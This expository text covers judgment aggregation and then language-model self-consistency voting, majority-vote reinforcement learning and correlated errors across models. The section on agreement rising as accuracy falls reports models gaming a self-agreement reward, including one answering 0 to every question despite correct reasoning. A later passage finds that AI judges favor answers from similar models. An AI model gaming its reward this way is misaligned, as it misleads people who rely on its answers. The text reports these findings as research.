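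A group can also allow some questions to go undecided. If the court accepts a proposition only when more than two-thirds of the judges do, it cannot contradict itself on this agenda. Any three groups that each contain more than two-thirds of the judges share at least one judge, who would have to hold the contradictory opinions. However, the rule can cause deadlock. With three judges it requires unanimity, so the court in the table would reach no finding on P, on Q or on liability.

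List considers systematicity the most promising condition to relax, and both premise-based and conclusion-based procedures relax it. The outcome then depends on which propositions the group treats as premises, and members may gain by misreporting their opinions. Under premise-based voting, Judge 3 could free the defendant by falsely denying the breach. In *Collective Wisdom*, List finds the same incentive in the French Constituent Assembly of 1789. Two of its three factions opposed a second chamber of parliament, one because it did not want a stable regime and the other because it thought a second chamber would not produce one. A vote on the premises would have favored the second chamber, so both factions would have had a reason to misreport their views on those premises. For AI agents with no stake in the result, the choice of premises is probably the greater worry, since whoever breaks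 the question into parts can influence the answer.

Premise-based voting can also overrule a unanimous group, as it would in the safety device case. *Judgment Aggregation* (Mongin, 2018) describes a later theorem that if the premises have enough logical connections among them, no rule can decide each premise separately, respect unanimity on every proposition and avoid giving one member control over all the premises.

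*Distance-based* rules instead treat all propositions alike. They choose the consistent set of answers that differs from the members' answers in the fewest places. In the contract case this produces a three-way tie, because each judge's answers differ from the other two judges' answers in four places in total. Endriss, Grandi and Porello (2012) showed in *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* that finding the result of one distance-based rule is intractable in general, whereas a computer can find the result of premise-based voting quickly.

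### Estimates that do not multiply

The dilemma also affects groups that estimate numbers. Dietrich and List (2026) give an example in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, where they also mention combining the outputs of several AI agents as one application of aggregation. In the example, three experts forecast a country's economy, and all of them accept that GDP equals GDP per worker times the number of workers.

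| | GDP per worker (euros) | Workers | GDP (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116,000 | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
| Expert 2 | 87,000 | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
| Expert 3 | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Median | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,900 billion |
| Average | 103,000 | 30 million | 3,016 billion |

Each expert's estimate of total output equals their productivity estimate times their workforce estimate, but this doesn't hold for the group's medians or averages. The median productivity times the median workforce is 2,756 billion euros, while the median output is 2,900 billion. The average productivity times the average workforce is 3,090 billion, while the average output is 3,016 billion.

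Dietrich and List prove that this extends beyond medians and averages. For any problem with an irreducible connection among three or more variables, they show that no rule satisfies six conditions. The first three are universal domain, collective rationality and anonymity. The fourth is a weaker form of systematicity, which lets a group use different rules for different variables as long as each estimate depends only on the members' estimates of that variable. Under the fifth, if the members split into two camps, each behind one complete set of estimates, the rule may not favor either set because of its content. Under the sixth, if a member switches to the group's estimates, the group's estimates must not change. Averaging fails the sixth condition. If half the members say 10 and half say 20, the average is 15, but it moves as soon as one member switches from 10 to 15.

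They conclude that the median, "though imperfect, performs reasonably well". A few absurd estimates barely affect it, and no member can pull it toward a preferred figure by exaggerating. It can also be very accurate. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported that about 800 visitors to a country fair had guessed the weight of an ox, and their median guess was 1,207 pounds when the true weight was 1,198. Larger groups have more accurate medians on any variable that members tend to judge competently, meaning that each member usually has a better than even chance of not overestimating it, and also of not underestimating it. But shared causes of error keep that accuracy short of certainty, as they do for majority votes, and the medians of connected variables can be inconsistent with one another.

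The remedy is again to choose premises. If the experts take medians only for productivity and workforce and then multiply them, they get a consistent GDP forecast of 2,756 billion euros. If they instead treat GDP and workforce as the premises, GDP is 2,900 billion euros and productivity rises from 106,000 to about 111,500 euros per worker. Dietrich and List warn that in a system as complex as an economy or the climate, there may be no clear way to decide which variables to treat as premises.

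### How often the procedures disagree

How much the choice of procedure matters depends on how often the majority contradicts itself, which List (2002) calculated in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*. A consistent voter can accept both premises, only P, only Q or neither. Suppose each voter independently takes one of these four positions with equal probability. Three voters can then combine in 4³ = 64 equally likely ways. The majority contradicts itself only when one voter accepts both premises, one accepts only P and one accepts only Q. This can happen in six ways, so the probability is 6/64, or 9.4%.

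The chance that voting on the premises and voting on the conclusion give different results rises to 22% for 11 voters and approaches 25% in large groups. Each premise has an even chance of winning a majority, so both win a quarter of the time. But only about a quarter of a large group accepts both premises, so the majority will almost certainly reject the conclusion.

Small departures from equal probabilities can greatly change the probability of a contradiction in large groups. If on average 30% of voters accept both premises, 25% accept only P, 25% accept only Q and 20% accept neither, the probability of a contradiction is 11% for three voters, 50% for 31 and 99.9% for 1,001. This is because 55% of voters on average accept each premise but only 30% accept the conclusion, and a large group reliably comes close to those shares. If instead 55% of voters accept both premises, the probability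 of a contradiction approaches zero as the group grows. For panels of three agents, the probability in List's examples ranges from about 9% to 22%, which is high enough to matter.

There is less evidence from real votes. List cites a study of three environmental measures on California's ballot in 1990. Voters passed two and rejected the third, but fewer than 6% of the sampled voters had voted for that combination. The combination would presumably have lost if it had been on the ballot as a single measure.

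### Which procedure finds the truth

Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006), in *Democratic answers to complex questions*, compared the two procedures by how often they reach the correct conclusion. Suppose each member of a panel of nine judges each of two premises correctly with probability 0.6, and that all these judgments are independent across voters and premises.

By Condorcet's formula, a majority of nine such voters is right about a single premise 73.3% of the time. If both premises are true, premise-based voting reaches the right conclusion only when both majorities are right, which happens 0.733² = 53.8% of the time. Under conclusion-based voting, each voter accepts the conclusion only after accepting both premises, which happens 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. At least five of the nine voters accept the conclusion only 18.9% of the time.

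If one premise is false, the panel should reject the conclusion. Premise-based voting then gives the wrong answer only when the majority is right about the true premise and wrong about the false one, which has probability 0.733 × 0.267 = 0.196. Conclusion-based voting gives the wrong answer only if at least five voters accept both premises, and each voter does so with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The same reasoning applies when both premises are false.

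| | Premise-based voting is right | Conclusion-based voting is right |
|---|---|---|
| Both premises true | 54% | 19% |
| One premise false | 80% | 96% |
| Both premises false | 93% | 99% |

Conclusion-based voting looks accurate in the last two rows mainly because it almost always rejects the conclusion. If each premise has an even chance of being true, this panel rejects the conclusion on 93% of questions. Overall, conclusion-based voting is right 77.5% of the time, compared with 76.9% for premise-based voting and 75% for a panel that always answers "no".

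The better procedure therefore depends on how likely the premises are to be true before anyone votes. For these nine voters, the two procedures are equally accurate when each premise is about 51% likely to be true, which makes the conclusion about 26% likely. If each premise is 70% likely, premise-based voting is right 69% of the time and conclusion-based voting 58%. If each is 30% likely, premise-based voting is right 84% of the time and conclusion-based voting 91%, but always answering "no" would also be right 91% of the time.

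A voting method's overall accuracy doesn't show how strong the evidence from a particular verdict is. If each premise has even odds, the conclusion starts out 25% likely. A "yes" raises that to 68% under conclusion-based voting but only to 54% under premise-based voting. A "no" lowers it only to 22% under conclusion-based voting but to 15% under premise-based voting. Conclusion-based voting therefore gives stronger evidence when the panel accepts a claim that depends on several premises than when it rejects one.

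When a conclusion needs only one of its premises to be true, the pattern reverses and voters accept the conclusion too easily. If both premises are false, the same nine voters correctly reject the conclusion only 19% of the time under conclusion-based voting.

### The square root of one half

The gap between the two procedures can become very large in large groups. A voter with competence p on each premise accepts a true conclusion with probability p², which is above one half only if p is above √0.5, or about 0.707. Voters with competence between 0.5 and 0.707 are usually right about each premise but usually reject a true conclusion. Adding such voters makes premise-based voting better and conclusion-based voting worse. With 101 voters of competence 0.6 and two true premises, premise-based voting is right about 96% of the time and conclusion-based voting about 0.2%. Above the threshold, both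 procedures improve with group size, but premise-based voting improves faster. For example, nine voters of competence 0.75 are right 90% of the time when they vote on the premises and 65% when they vote on the conclusion.

List extends the result to any number of premises. With k premises, the threshold is the k-th root of one half, which is 0.79 for three premises and 0.93 for ten. An agent that gets each of ten independent steps right 90% of the time gets all ten right only 35% of the time, so a panel of such agents would usually reject a sound ten-step argument if it voted only on the conclusion.

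The same threshold shows a weakness of premise-based voting, which treats a premise as settled once it has a bare majority. If a premise starts at even odds and passes 2–1, it is only as likely to be true as a single voter is to be right. If the three judges have a competence of 0.6 and P and Q each pass 2–1, each premise is 60% likely to be true and the defendant is 36% likely to be liable, yet premise-based voting finds the defendant liable. With these votes, the verdict is more likely right than wrong only if the judges' competence exceeds 0.707.

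A user who knows how competent the voters are can do better by using the margins. The user calculates from each margin the probability that its premise is true, and accepts the conclusion if the product of the two probabilities is above one half. For nine voters of competence 0.6, two 6–3 majorities are enough, but a 6–3 and a 5–4 majority are not. If each premise is equally likely to be true or false, this rule is right 78.6% of the time, slightly better than either procedure. The rule requires an estimate of competence, which users of AI panels often lack.

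### Right for the wrong reasons

A voter can correctly reject a conclusion for the wrong reasons. Suppose the conclusion requires both P and Q, and P is true but Q is false. Voters who judge each premise independently, with a 60% chance of being right, reject the conclusion 76% of the time but judge both premises correctly only 36% of the time. More than half of the correct rejections therefore come from voters who are wrong about at least one premise, including some who are wrong about both.

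Bovens and Rabinowicz therefore distinguish reaching the truth for the right reasons from reaching it for any reasons. Premise-based voting is always better by the first standard. List counts a premise-based verdict as right for the right reasons if the majority is correct on each premise, and a conclusion-based verdict if a majority of voters each judge both premises correctly. For the nine voters, these probabilities are 54% and 19%, whichever premises are true. By the second standard, Bovens and Rabinowicz still mostly prefer premise-based voting, but they accept that conclusion-based voting is sometimes more reliable, as it is in the nine-voter example when a premise is false.

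The standard that matters depends on what the group will do with its answer. For a single decision, a correct verdict may be enough. But a court has to publish reasons that later courts will rely on, and an engineer who rejects a flawed bridge design because of an imaginary fault may approve the next design that has the real fault.

### When everyone shares a mistake about one premise

So far the voters have erred independently. Now suppose they all take their view of Q from the same source, which is right 60% of the time, but still judge P independently. Each voter is as competent as before on both premises.

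The two procedures now always agree, whereas with independent voters and even odds on each premise they disagree on 18% of questions. If the source leads everyone to reject Q, everyone rejects the conclusion. If it leads everyone to accept Q, each voter accepts the conclusion exactly when they accept P, so the vote on the conclusion repeats the vote on P. The panel is perfectly coherent because its members no longer provide separate evidence about Q.

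| | Premise-based, independent errors | Conclusion-based, independent errors | Either procedure, shared view of Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 54% | 19% | 44% |
| P true, Q false | 80% | 96% | 71% |
| P false, Q true | 80% | 96% | 84% |
| Both false | 93% | 99% | 89% |

With even odds on each premise, the shared source reduces overall accuracy to 72%, from about 77% for either procedure with independent voters. The source does help conclusion-based voting when both premises are true, because voters no longer reject the conclusion over separate mistakes about Q. But even then, accuracy cannot rise above 60%, because adding voters does not correct the source's errors. If P is true and Q is false, adding voters lowers accuracy from 71% toward 60%. Small panels sometimes reject P by mistake and so reach the right verdict, but large panels almost never make that mistake.

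The vote counts are also misleading. The panel always votes 9–0 on Q, but because all nine votes repeat one source, their combined likelihood ratio is only 1.5. A 7–2 vote on P looks far less secure but has a likelihood ratio of about 7.6.

Premise-based voting cannot correct the shared mistake, but it separates Q from the rest of the argument so that someone can check it. If an outside check settles Q for certain and the panel votes only on P, overall accuracy rises from 72% to 87%. Checking P instead would raise it only to 80%, even though the voters visibly disagree about P.

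## What repeated answers from one model show

Voters who all take one premise from the same source provide less evidence than the same number of independent voters. Repeated answers from a single model share much more than one premise, because the same training produced all of them. They are also the easiest votes to collect, so people widely use them to choose an answer and to judge how far to trust it.

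### How self-consistency works

A language model writes a reply piece by piece, and at each step it gives every possible next piece a probability. Under *greedy decoding* it always takes the most probable piece, so it should give the same reply every time. Under *sampling* it picks at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called *temperature* controls how often it picks an unlikely piece. The self-consistency method of Wang and colleagues relies on sampling to produce different chains of reasoning. Each reply includes the model's reasoning, but a program extracts and counts only the final answers.

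One test question describes a 60-mile bike trip with two stops, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end, and asks for the distance between the stops. The greedy-decoding reply left out the second stop and gave 40 miles. Two sampled replies gave the right answer, 25, but one subtracted both distances from 60 while the other first worked out that the second stop came at mile 45.

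Voting over 40 samples per question raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Five or ten samples usually brought most of the gain. Weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to that reply made almost no difference (74.1%), because those probabilities were about the same for right and wrong replies. The share of samples that gave the winning answer, also called self-consistency, did rise with accuracy on GSM8K, so the paper suggested using it as a measure of the model's uncertainty.

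### What unlimited sampling would find

Repeated samples on any one question satisfy Condorcet's assumption of independence unusually well, because each is a separate random draw. If the question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time, a majority of 101 samples is right 98% of the time. If the model gives the right answer only 40% of the time, the majority is right 2% of the time. The votes split about 60 to 40 in both cases, so the user can't tell from the split which case it is.

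When there are more than two possible answers, the right one needs only to be more probable than each of the others to win a very large vote almost every time. *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2026) describes a model that gives four different answers with probabilities of 40%, 25%, 20% and 15%. A very large vote almost always picks the first answer. If that answer is right, voting raises accuracy from the 40% of a single sample to nearly 100%, but if the second answer is right, voting lowers accuracy from 25% to nearly zero.

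With unlimited samples, the accuracy of a vote is therefore the share of questions on which the model's most probable answer is right. Komiyama and colleagues estimated this limit from at least 80 samples per question. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the limit was 90% on the 2025 problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. A vote among five samples was right about 85% of the time. More samples can close that gap, but on the remaining 10% of problems they make the vote more likely to settle on a wrong answer.

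Extra samples only help to identify the model's most probable answer, so the paper's method stops sampling once the counts give strong evidence that the leading answer is the most probable one. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the method matched the accuracy of a fixed ten samples with an average of three, and that of a fixed hundred with an average of about ten. It stops soonest when the first few samples agree, whether or not they are right.

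Someone who wants to know how consistent a model is in general has to choose between asking more questions and sampling each question more often. Nowak (2025), in *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs*, analyzed this choice for yes-or-no questions. If the model says yes to a question with probability p, its *self-consistency error* on that question is the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is how often a sample disagrees with the model's own preferred answer. With m questions and n samples of each, the expected squared error of the estimated average is at most

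$$\frac{1}{8m} + \frac{1}{\pi n} + \frac{1}{2mn}$$

The first term reflects chance in which questions are drawn. The second arises because small samples make a model look more consistent than it is. A model that is evenly split on a question has a self-consistency error of 50%, but two samples will match half the time, so the average estimate from two samples is only 25%. With ten samples it is 38%, and with fifty it is 44%. For a fixed total of B samples, the bound is smallest at m = √(πB/8) questions and n = √(8B/π) samples per question. For 10,000 samples, that is about 63 questions with 160 samples each. Self-consistency error does not measure accuracy, and it is zero for a model that gives the same wrong answer every time.

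### An audit with 265,000 samples

Only data can show how often a consistent answer is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) uses the coursework of 53 graduate students, who each drew 50 samples per question from models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. The questions came from AIME, whose answers are whole numbers below 1,000, and GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options each. Each student compared one of three pairs of conditions on the same questions: GPT-4.1 nano and the larger GPT-4.1 mini, mini with and without written reasoning, or mini and the full GPT-4.1. This produced 5,300 entries, each containing one student's 50 samples for one question under one condition, for a total of 265,000 samples.

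For each condition, Ding calculated the rank correlation between agreement (the share of samples that gave the most common answer) and whether that answer was right. A value of 1 would mean that agreement ordered the entries as well as possible, and 0 would mean it did not help order them.

| Model | GPQA: mean agreement | GPQA: majority right | GPQA: correlation | AIME: mean agreement | AIME: majority right | AIME: correlation |
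|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 76% | 40% | 0.21 | 39% | 23% | 0.47 |
| Mini (compared with nano) | 83% | 51% | 0.30 | 51% | 32% | 0.59 |
| Mini, no written reasoning | 80% | 52% | 0.26 | 58% | 36% | 0.55 |
| Mini, written reasoning | 79% | 58% | 0.38 | 61% | 44% | 0.58 |
| Mini (compared with GPT-4.1) | 82% | 52% | 0.35 | 46% | 24% | 0.52 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 48% | 0.20 | 46% | 17% | 0.31 |

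All twelve correlations are positive, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59. The weakest is for GPT-4.1 on GPQA, where its samples agreed with each other more than any other model's did, but it was no more accurate than mini. At least 80% of its samples agreed on 77% of GPQA entries, and the majority answer was wrong on 48% of those entries.

The same data give a likelihood ratio for agreement of at least 80%, calculated here from the rounded GPQA figures:

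| Model | Entries with at least 80% agreement | Majority wrong on these | Majority wrong on all entries | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 50% | 50% | 60% | 1.5 |
| Mini (compared with GPT-4.1) | 62% | 36% | 48% | 1.6 |
| Mini, written reasoning | 59% | 28% | 42% | 1.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% | 52% | 1.2 |

A single yes from an agent that is right 70% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 2.3, while forty or more matching samples from GPT-4.1 have a ratio of only 1.2. Ding suggests that OpenAI's post-training may have made the model's answers more uniform without making them more accurate, but the data cannot establish the cause.

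Repeating the whole exercise would still have missed many of these errors. On 28% of the GPQA questions put to GPT-4.1, every student who asked the question got samples that agreed at least 80% of the time but were right no more than 30% of the time, even though the students had written their own prompts.

Some of the agreement had little to do with the content of the options. Ding drew 50 samples for each of 48 GPQA questions with the options in their original order, then repeated this for two random reorderings. A model that favored an option for its content should have kept choosing it when its letter changed. Mini's majority answer had the same content in all three orders on only 35% of questions, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. After shuffling, Mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%, though these drops are uncertain with so few questions. Both models chose D only about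 15% of the time, whatever its content.

Agreement was more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. Stopping once the samples reached a consensus reduced the number of samples by 60% with no loss of accuracy. Sending questions with low agreement to a larger model did not help. The best such scheme was right 36% of the time, compared with 40% for always using mini.

The students may have shared code, their prompts varied, and nobody recorded which version of each model they used, so Ding repeated the comparison of mini and GPT-4.1 on 48 GPQA questions with known versions. GPT-4.1 was again more consistent (89% against 82%) and no more accurate (48% for both). Some GPQA questions seem to be ambiguous or to have wrong answers in the key, which would make the models look worse than they are.

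GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and is far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the 48% figure can't be assumed to hold for them. The newest models Ding tested were three from Anthropic, each sampled ten times on each of 48 GPQA questions. When at least 80% of samples agreed, Claude Haiku 4.5 was wrong 43% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 20% and Claude Opus 4.7 36%. Opus was the largest and most consistent of the three, but Sonnet's agreement was better evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.3 against 1.3 for Opus. With so few questions, that ranking could easily change.

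### Why agreement meant more on AIME

For every model, agreement among repeated answers was a better guide to correctness on AIME than on GPQA, even though the models got fewer AIME problems right. The most likely reason is the number of possible answers. When a model cannot solve an AIME problem, its guesses can scatter over a thousand numbers, and the low agreement is a sign that it is having difficulty. GPQA has only four options per question, so a bias such as avoiding D can make a model's guesses match.

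GPT-4.1's agreement on GPQA was also often close to 100%, so it could do little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Errors in GPQA's answer key would weaken any measure of confidence. The two tests also differ in subject and difficulty, so the comparison cannot show how much each factor contributes.

### Training a model on its own majority

Agreement can also serve as a training signal. In *reinforcement learning*, a model answers questions, a program rewards the good answers, and training makes the rewarded replies more likely. The program usually needs an answer key. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the key with a vote among the model's own replies. The method is called *test-time reinforcement learning* because the model trains on the same questions it has to answer. The model samples 64 replies to each question, and the most frequent answer becomes the label.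 Replies that match the label earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. The model votes again after each update, so the labels change as it learns.

The gains were large in mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, went from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. On GPQA it fell from 29.1% to 27.7%, and none of the six main models gained more than five points there. *CoRE* (2026) later measured an average gain of 20.4 points from majority-vote training across 42 model-benchmark pairs.

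After training only on its own majority votes, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave single replies that were more accurate on average than the untrained model's majority answer from 64 replies. Zuo and colleagues attribute this partly to better labels as the model improves, and partly to a "lucky hit" effect, in which a wrong label still gives many replies the right reward. At the start of training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were. Suppose that 64 replies contain the right answer 6 times, one wrong answer 10 times and 48 other wrong answers once each. The label is wrong, but the 48 scattered replies correctly get no reward, so 75% of the rewards are right. Lucky hits can't be the whole explanation, because the only replies rewarded in this example are the ten that share a wrong answer.

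Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer a more complete explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Each training step combines the updates from many questions and applies them to the same model. In the models they measured, a question's own update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to that question. In the first step of one run, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update still made right answers more likely on 82% of them. Mistakes specific to one question push the model in unrelated directions and mostly cancel out, while correct labels tend to push it in the same direction.

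They tested this by corrupting about 20% of the rewards from a true answer key. Random errors left the direction of the average update almost unchanged (a cosine of about 1, where 0 means unrelated). When they marked the longest right replies as wrong and the shortest wrong replies as right, the cosine fell to 0.29. With 31% of the rewards corrupted this way, it was −0.13, so training would have pushed the model away from the right answers. Common-mode failures do far more damage than independent ones in training, as they do in a vote.

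Training on the answer key still worked better. After 20 steps, it had raised the accuracy of one model's votes on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 84.5%, while majority-vote training had raised it to 77.2%.

### When agreement rises and accuracy falls

The majority reward is higher when answers match, so a model can maximize it by giving the same answer to every problem. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) saw this in Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* On a set of about 17,000 competition problems, the model's accuracy at first rose as fast as it did with an answer key. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps, then fell sharply just as the reward jumped. By then the model was writing almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem.

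*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that a Qwen2.5-3B model trained on science questions learned to answer 0 to everything, even when it had reasoned correctly. Asked for the amount of sucrose in a solution, it correctly worked out 68.4 grams and then gave 0 as its final answer. Because all its samples agreed, it received the full reward. This is the most extreme kind of shared error, since the same mistake appears on every question and nothing cancels it.

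Collapse is not inevitable. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, trained five small models on six benchmarks and recorded final rather than peak accuracy. With the plain majority reward, accuracy rose in 23 of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark and fell in four, and the other three runs collapsed. In the worst of the four, accuracy on multiple-choice mathematics questions fell from 39.5% to 10.9%.

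Agreement can also rise faster than accuracy without any collapse. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B's agreement on AIME 2024 rose much faster when it trained on its own majority answers than when it trained on the true answers. Its accuracy stopped improving around step 125, soon after agreement reached its ceiling.

The cause is a feedback loop on each question. Whichever answer leads the vote earns the reward, becomes more probable and leads the next vote by more. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, studied this loop on multiple-choice questions and counted a question as decided once one answer reached 95% probability. They kept training on some sets of questions for 300 steps, and the winning answer never changed on any of the 1,792 decided questions in those sets. When two answers start close together, chance in a few early samples can determine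 which one wins. In one simulation, the answer that began in second place won 30% of the time.

A model's most common answer to a hard question is often wrong. Once the model settles on one answer to most questions, it agrees with itself almost completely whether it is right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio of its agreement approaches 1. A user who sampled such a model 50 times would learn little more than by asking it once.

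Researchers have tried to make the reward harder to exploit. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also asks each question in different words and bases the reward on agreement between the answers to the two versions. This kept training stable on three Qwen models whose accuracy dropped sharply under the plain majority reward. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), concludes that such safeguards reduce the problem but leave the reward tied to the model's own answers. Shafayat and colleagues recommend regularly testing the model on a small set of questions with known answers and stopping training when its accuracy peaks.

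## How often different models make the same mistakes

Sampling a model again cannot expose a mistake it makes nearly every time. A model from another company might, which is the main reason to build a panel from several companies' models. Researchers have tested whether models share mistakes by giving many of them the same questions, with known answers, and counting how often they miss the same question and, when they do, how often they give the same wrong answer.

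### When two models are both wrong

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers from two public leaderboards. Stanford's HELM had 71 models answering 14,042 four-option questions, and a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face had 349 models answering 12,032 questions, most with ten options. For each pair of models, the paper counted how often both picked the same wrong option on the questions they both got wrong.

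If two models each pick a wrong answer at random on a question with k options, they pick the same one with probability 1/(k − 1). This chance rate is 33% on Helm and averages 12.7% on Hugging Face. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on Helm and 42% on Hugging Face. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm matched more often than chance.

Some pairs of models nearly always gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Two related Llama models from Meta did so, unsurprisingly, on 97% of the questions that both missed. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, did so on 99.87%, even though no public information connects them. They were both wrong on about 22% of all questions, so comparing their answers would almost never have exposed those errors.

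Kim and colleagues then estimated what makes a pair more likely to match. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points to the match rate, and sharing a base architecture added about 8. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2 points. Accuracy mattered more there. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their match rate was about 13 points higher.

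Agreement between models is weaker evidence when they make the same mistakes. Suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly. If they err independently and choose the same wrong answer a third of the time when both are wrong, an answer they agree on is right 94% of the time. If they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, that falls to 90%. If their errors are also correlated at 0.5, so that they tend to miss the same questions, it falls to 84%.

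These leaderboards covered models that are now old. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) gave nine newer models the same human-written puzzles and compared them on 193 that all nine completed without a technical error. Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28% of these puzzles overall, but 73% of the ones that GPT-6.1 failed. The two models failed about 33 of the same puzzles, compared with about 13 if their failures had been independent. There were 17 puzzles that none of the nine models solved.

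### Similarity beyond accuracy

Two accurate models often give the same answer simply because both are right, so their overall agreement exaggerates how alike they are. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this with a measure called *chance adjusted probabilistic agreement*, or CAPA:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

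Here c_obs is how often the two models agree and c_exp is how often independent models with the same accuracies would. For models with accuracies a₁ and a₂ that each pick one of k options,

$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + \frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{k-1}$$

The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both pick the same wrong option. Two models that are right on 70% of four-option questions would agree 52% of the time by chance. If they agree 76% of the time, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52)/0.48 = 0.5. A score of 0 means they agree no more often than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it also reflects how sure the models were.

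Goel and colleagues used the measure to study nine AI judges, which graded free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Each judge gave higher marks to models that were more similar to itself, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 after adjusting for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as right, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the small Qwen model was less accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, getting 41% right compared with 51% for the Llama model. Kim and colleagues explain that, in their own data, a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake. A judge from a different company therefore gives limited protection if it is prone to the same errors.

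Differences between models were useful in training. In *weak-to-strong training*, a larger "student" model learns from a smaller supervisor's answers and can end up outperforming it. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the students' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, while the supervisors' was 79.2%. Students gained more on tasks where they had been less similar to their supervisor. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for the gap in accuracy.

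Goel and colleagues trained other copies of the students on true answers to find out what the students had learned from their supervisors. The supervisor's student was right on 42% of the questions that the supervisor got right and the copy got wrong, but on only about 12% of those that both got wrong. The students had apparently picked up knowledge that only their supervisors had. The correlation is harder to interpret. Similarity varied mostly from task to task and hardly at all between pairs on the same task, so some other feature of the tasks could explain part of the correlation.

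### Questions that every model gets wrong

A panel of models is limited by its *co-failure rate*, the share of questions that every member gets wrong. This rate can be low even if two members often fail together, because another member may answer correctly. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured the rate for a pool of 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

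Chen first proves that the co-failure rate, β, limits the accuracy of any method that returns one of the members' answers. Majority voting is one such method. Another is a *router*, a program that decides which model should answer each question. When every member is wrong, the returned answer is wrong too, so accuracy cannot exceed 1 − β. A router that always picked a correct model when there was one would reach this limit exactly. The limit does not apply to methods that write a new answer.

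All 67 models answered 330 of the competition problems in MATH-500. Every model was wrong on 17 of these, a co-failure rate of 5.2%, so no vote or router could have been right on more than 94.8%. The best single model was right on 83.6%, so combining models could have added at most 11.2 percentage points. Much of that gain may be unachievable, because when Chen tested four routers on an easier mix of questions with 15 models, the best router captured only about 9% of the possible gain, which was not clearly different from zero.

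Pairwise correlations do not determine how often a whole panel fails together, so Chen checked how far off a prediction based on them would be. The prediction uses hidden scores, as in the simulation by Sasahara and colleagues. The predicted co-failure rate is 2.1% with one average correlation for all the models and 2.3% with a separate correlation for every pair. At those rates, all the models would have failed together on seven or eight questions, but they did so on 17. The gap was absent for two models and widened as more were added, as would happen if there were a small set of questions that every model gets wrong.

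Using the correlation between the errors themselves (0.53) in the same calculation, instead of the correlation between the hidden scores (0.78), makes the observed rate look 32 times too high instead of about 2.5 times. The mistake is easy to make, and Chen reports making it in an earlier version of the analysis.

Chen's other tests used smaller sets of questions and often fewer models:

| Questions | Models | All models wrong | Co-failure rate | 95% interval |
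|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% | 3.0–8.1% |
| Hardest MATH problems | 67 | 13 of 298 | 4.4% | 2.3–7.3% |
| Programming contests | 18 | 5 of 63 | 7.9% | 2.6–17.6% |
| GPQA, free response | 18 | 10 of 79 | 12.7% | 6.2–22.0% |
| GPQA, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | 0% | 0–3% |
| MMLU-Pro, multiple choice | 15 | 6 of 200 | 3.0% | 1.1–6.4% |

The MATH-500 result rests on only 17 questions, and some of them may be grading mistakes. The grading program matched final answers in a fixed form, and the best score, 83.6%, is low for this test. Chen does not report checking the 17 by hand. If ten were grading mistakes, the rate would fall to about 2.1% and would no longer exceed the prediction.

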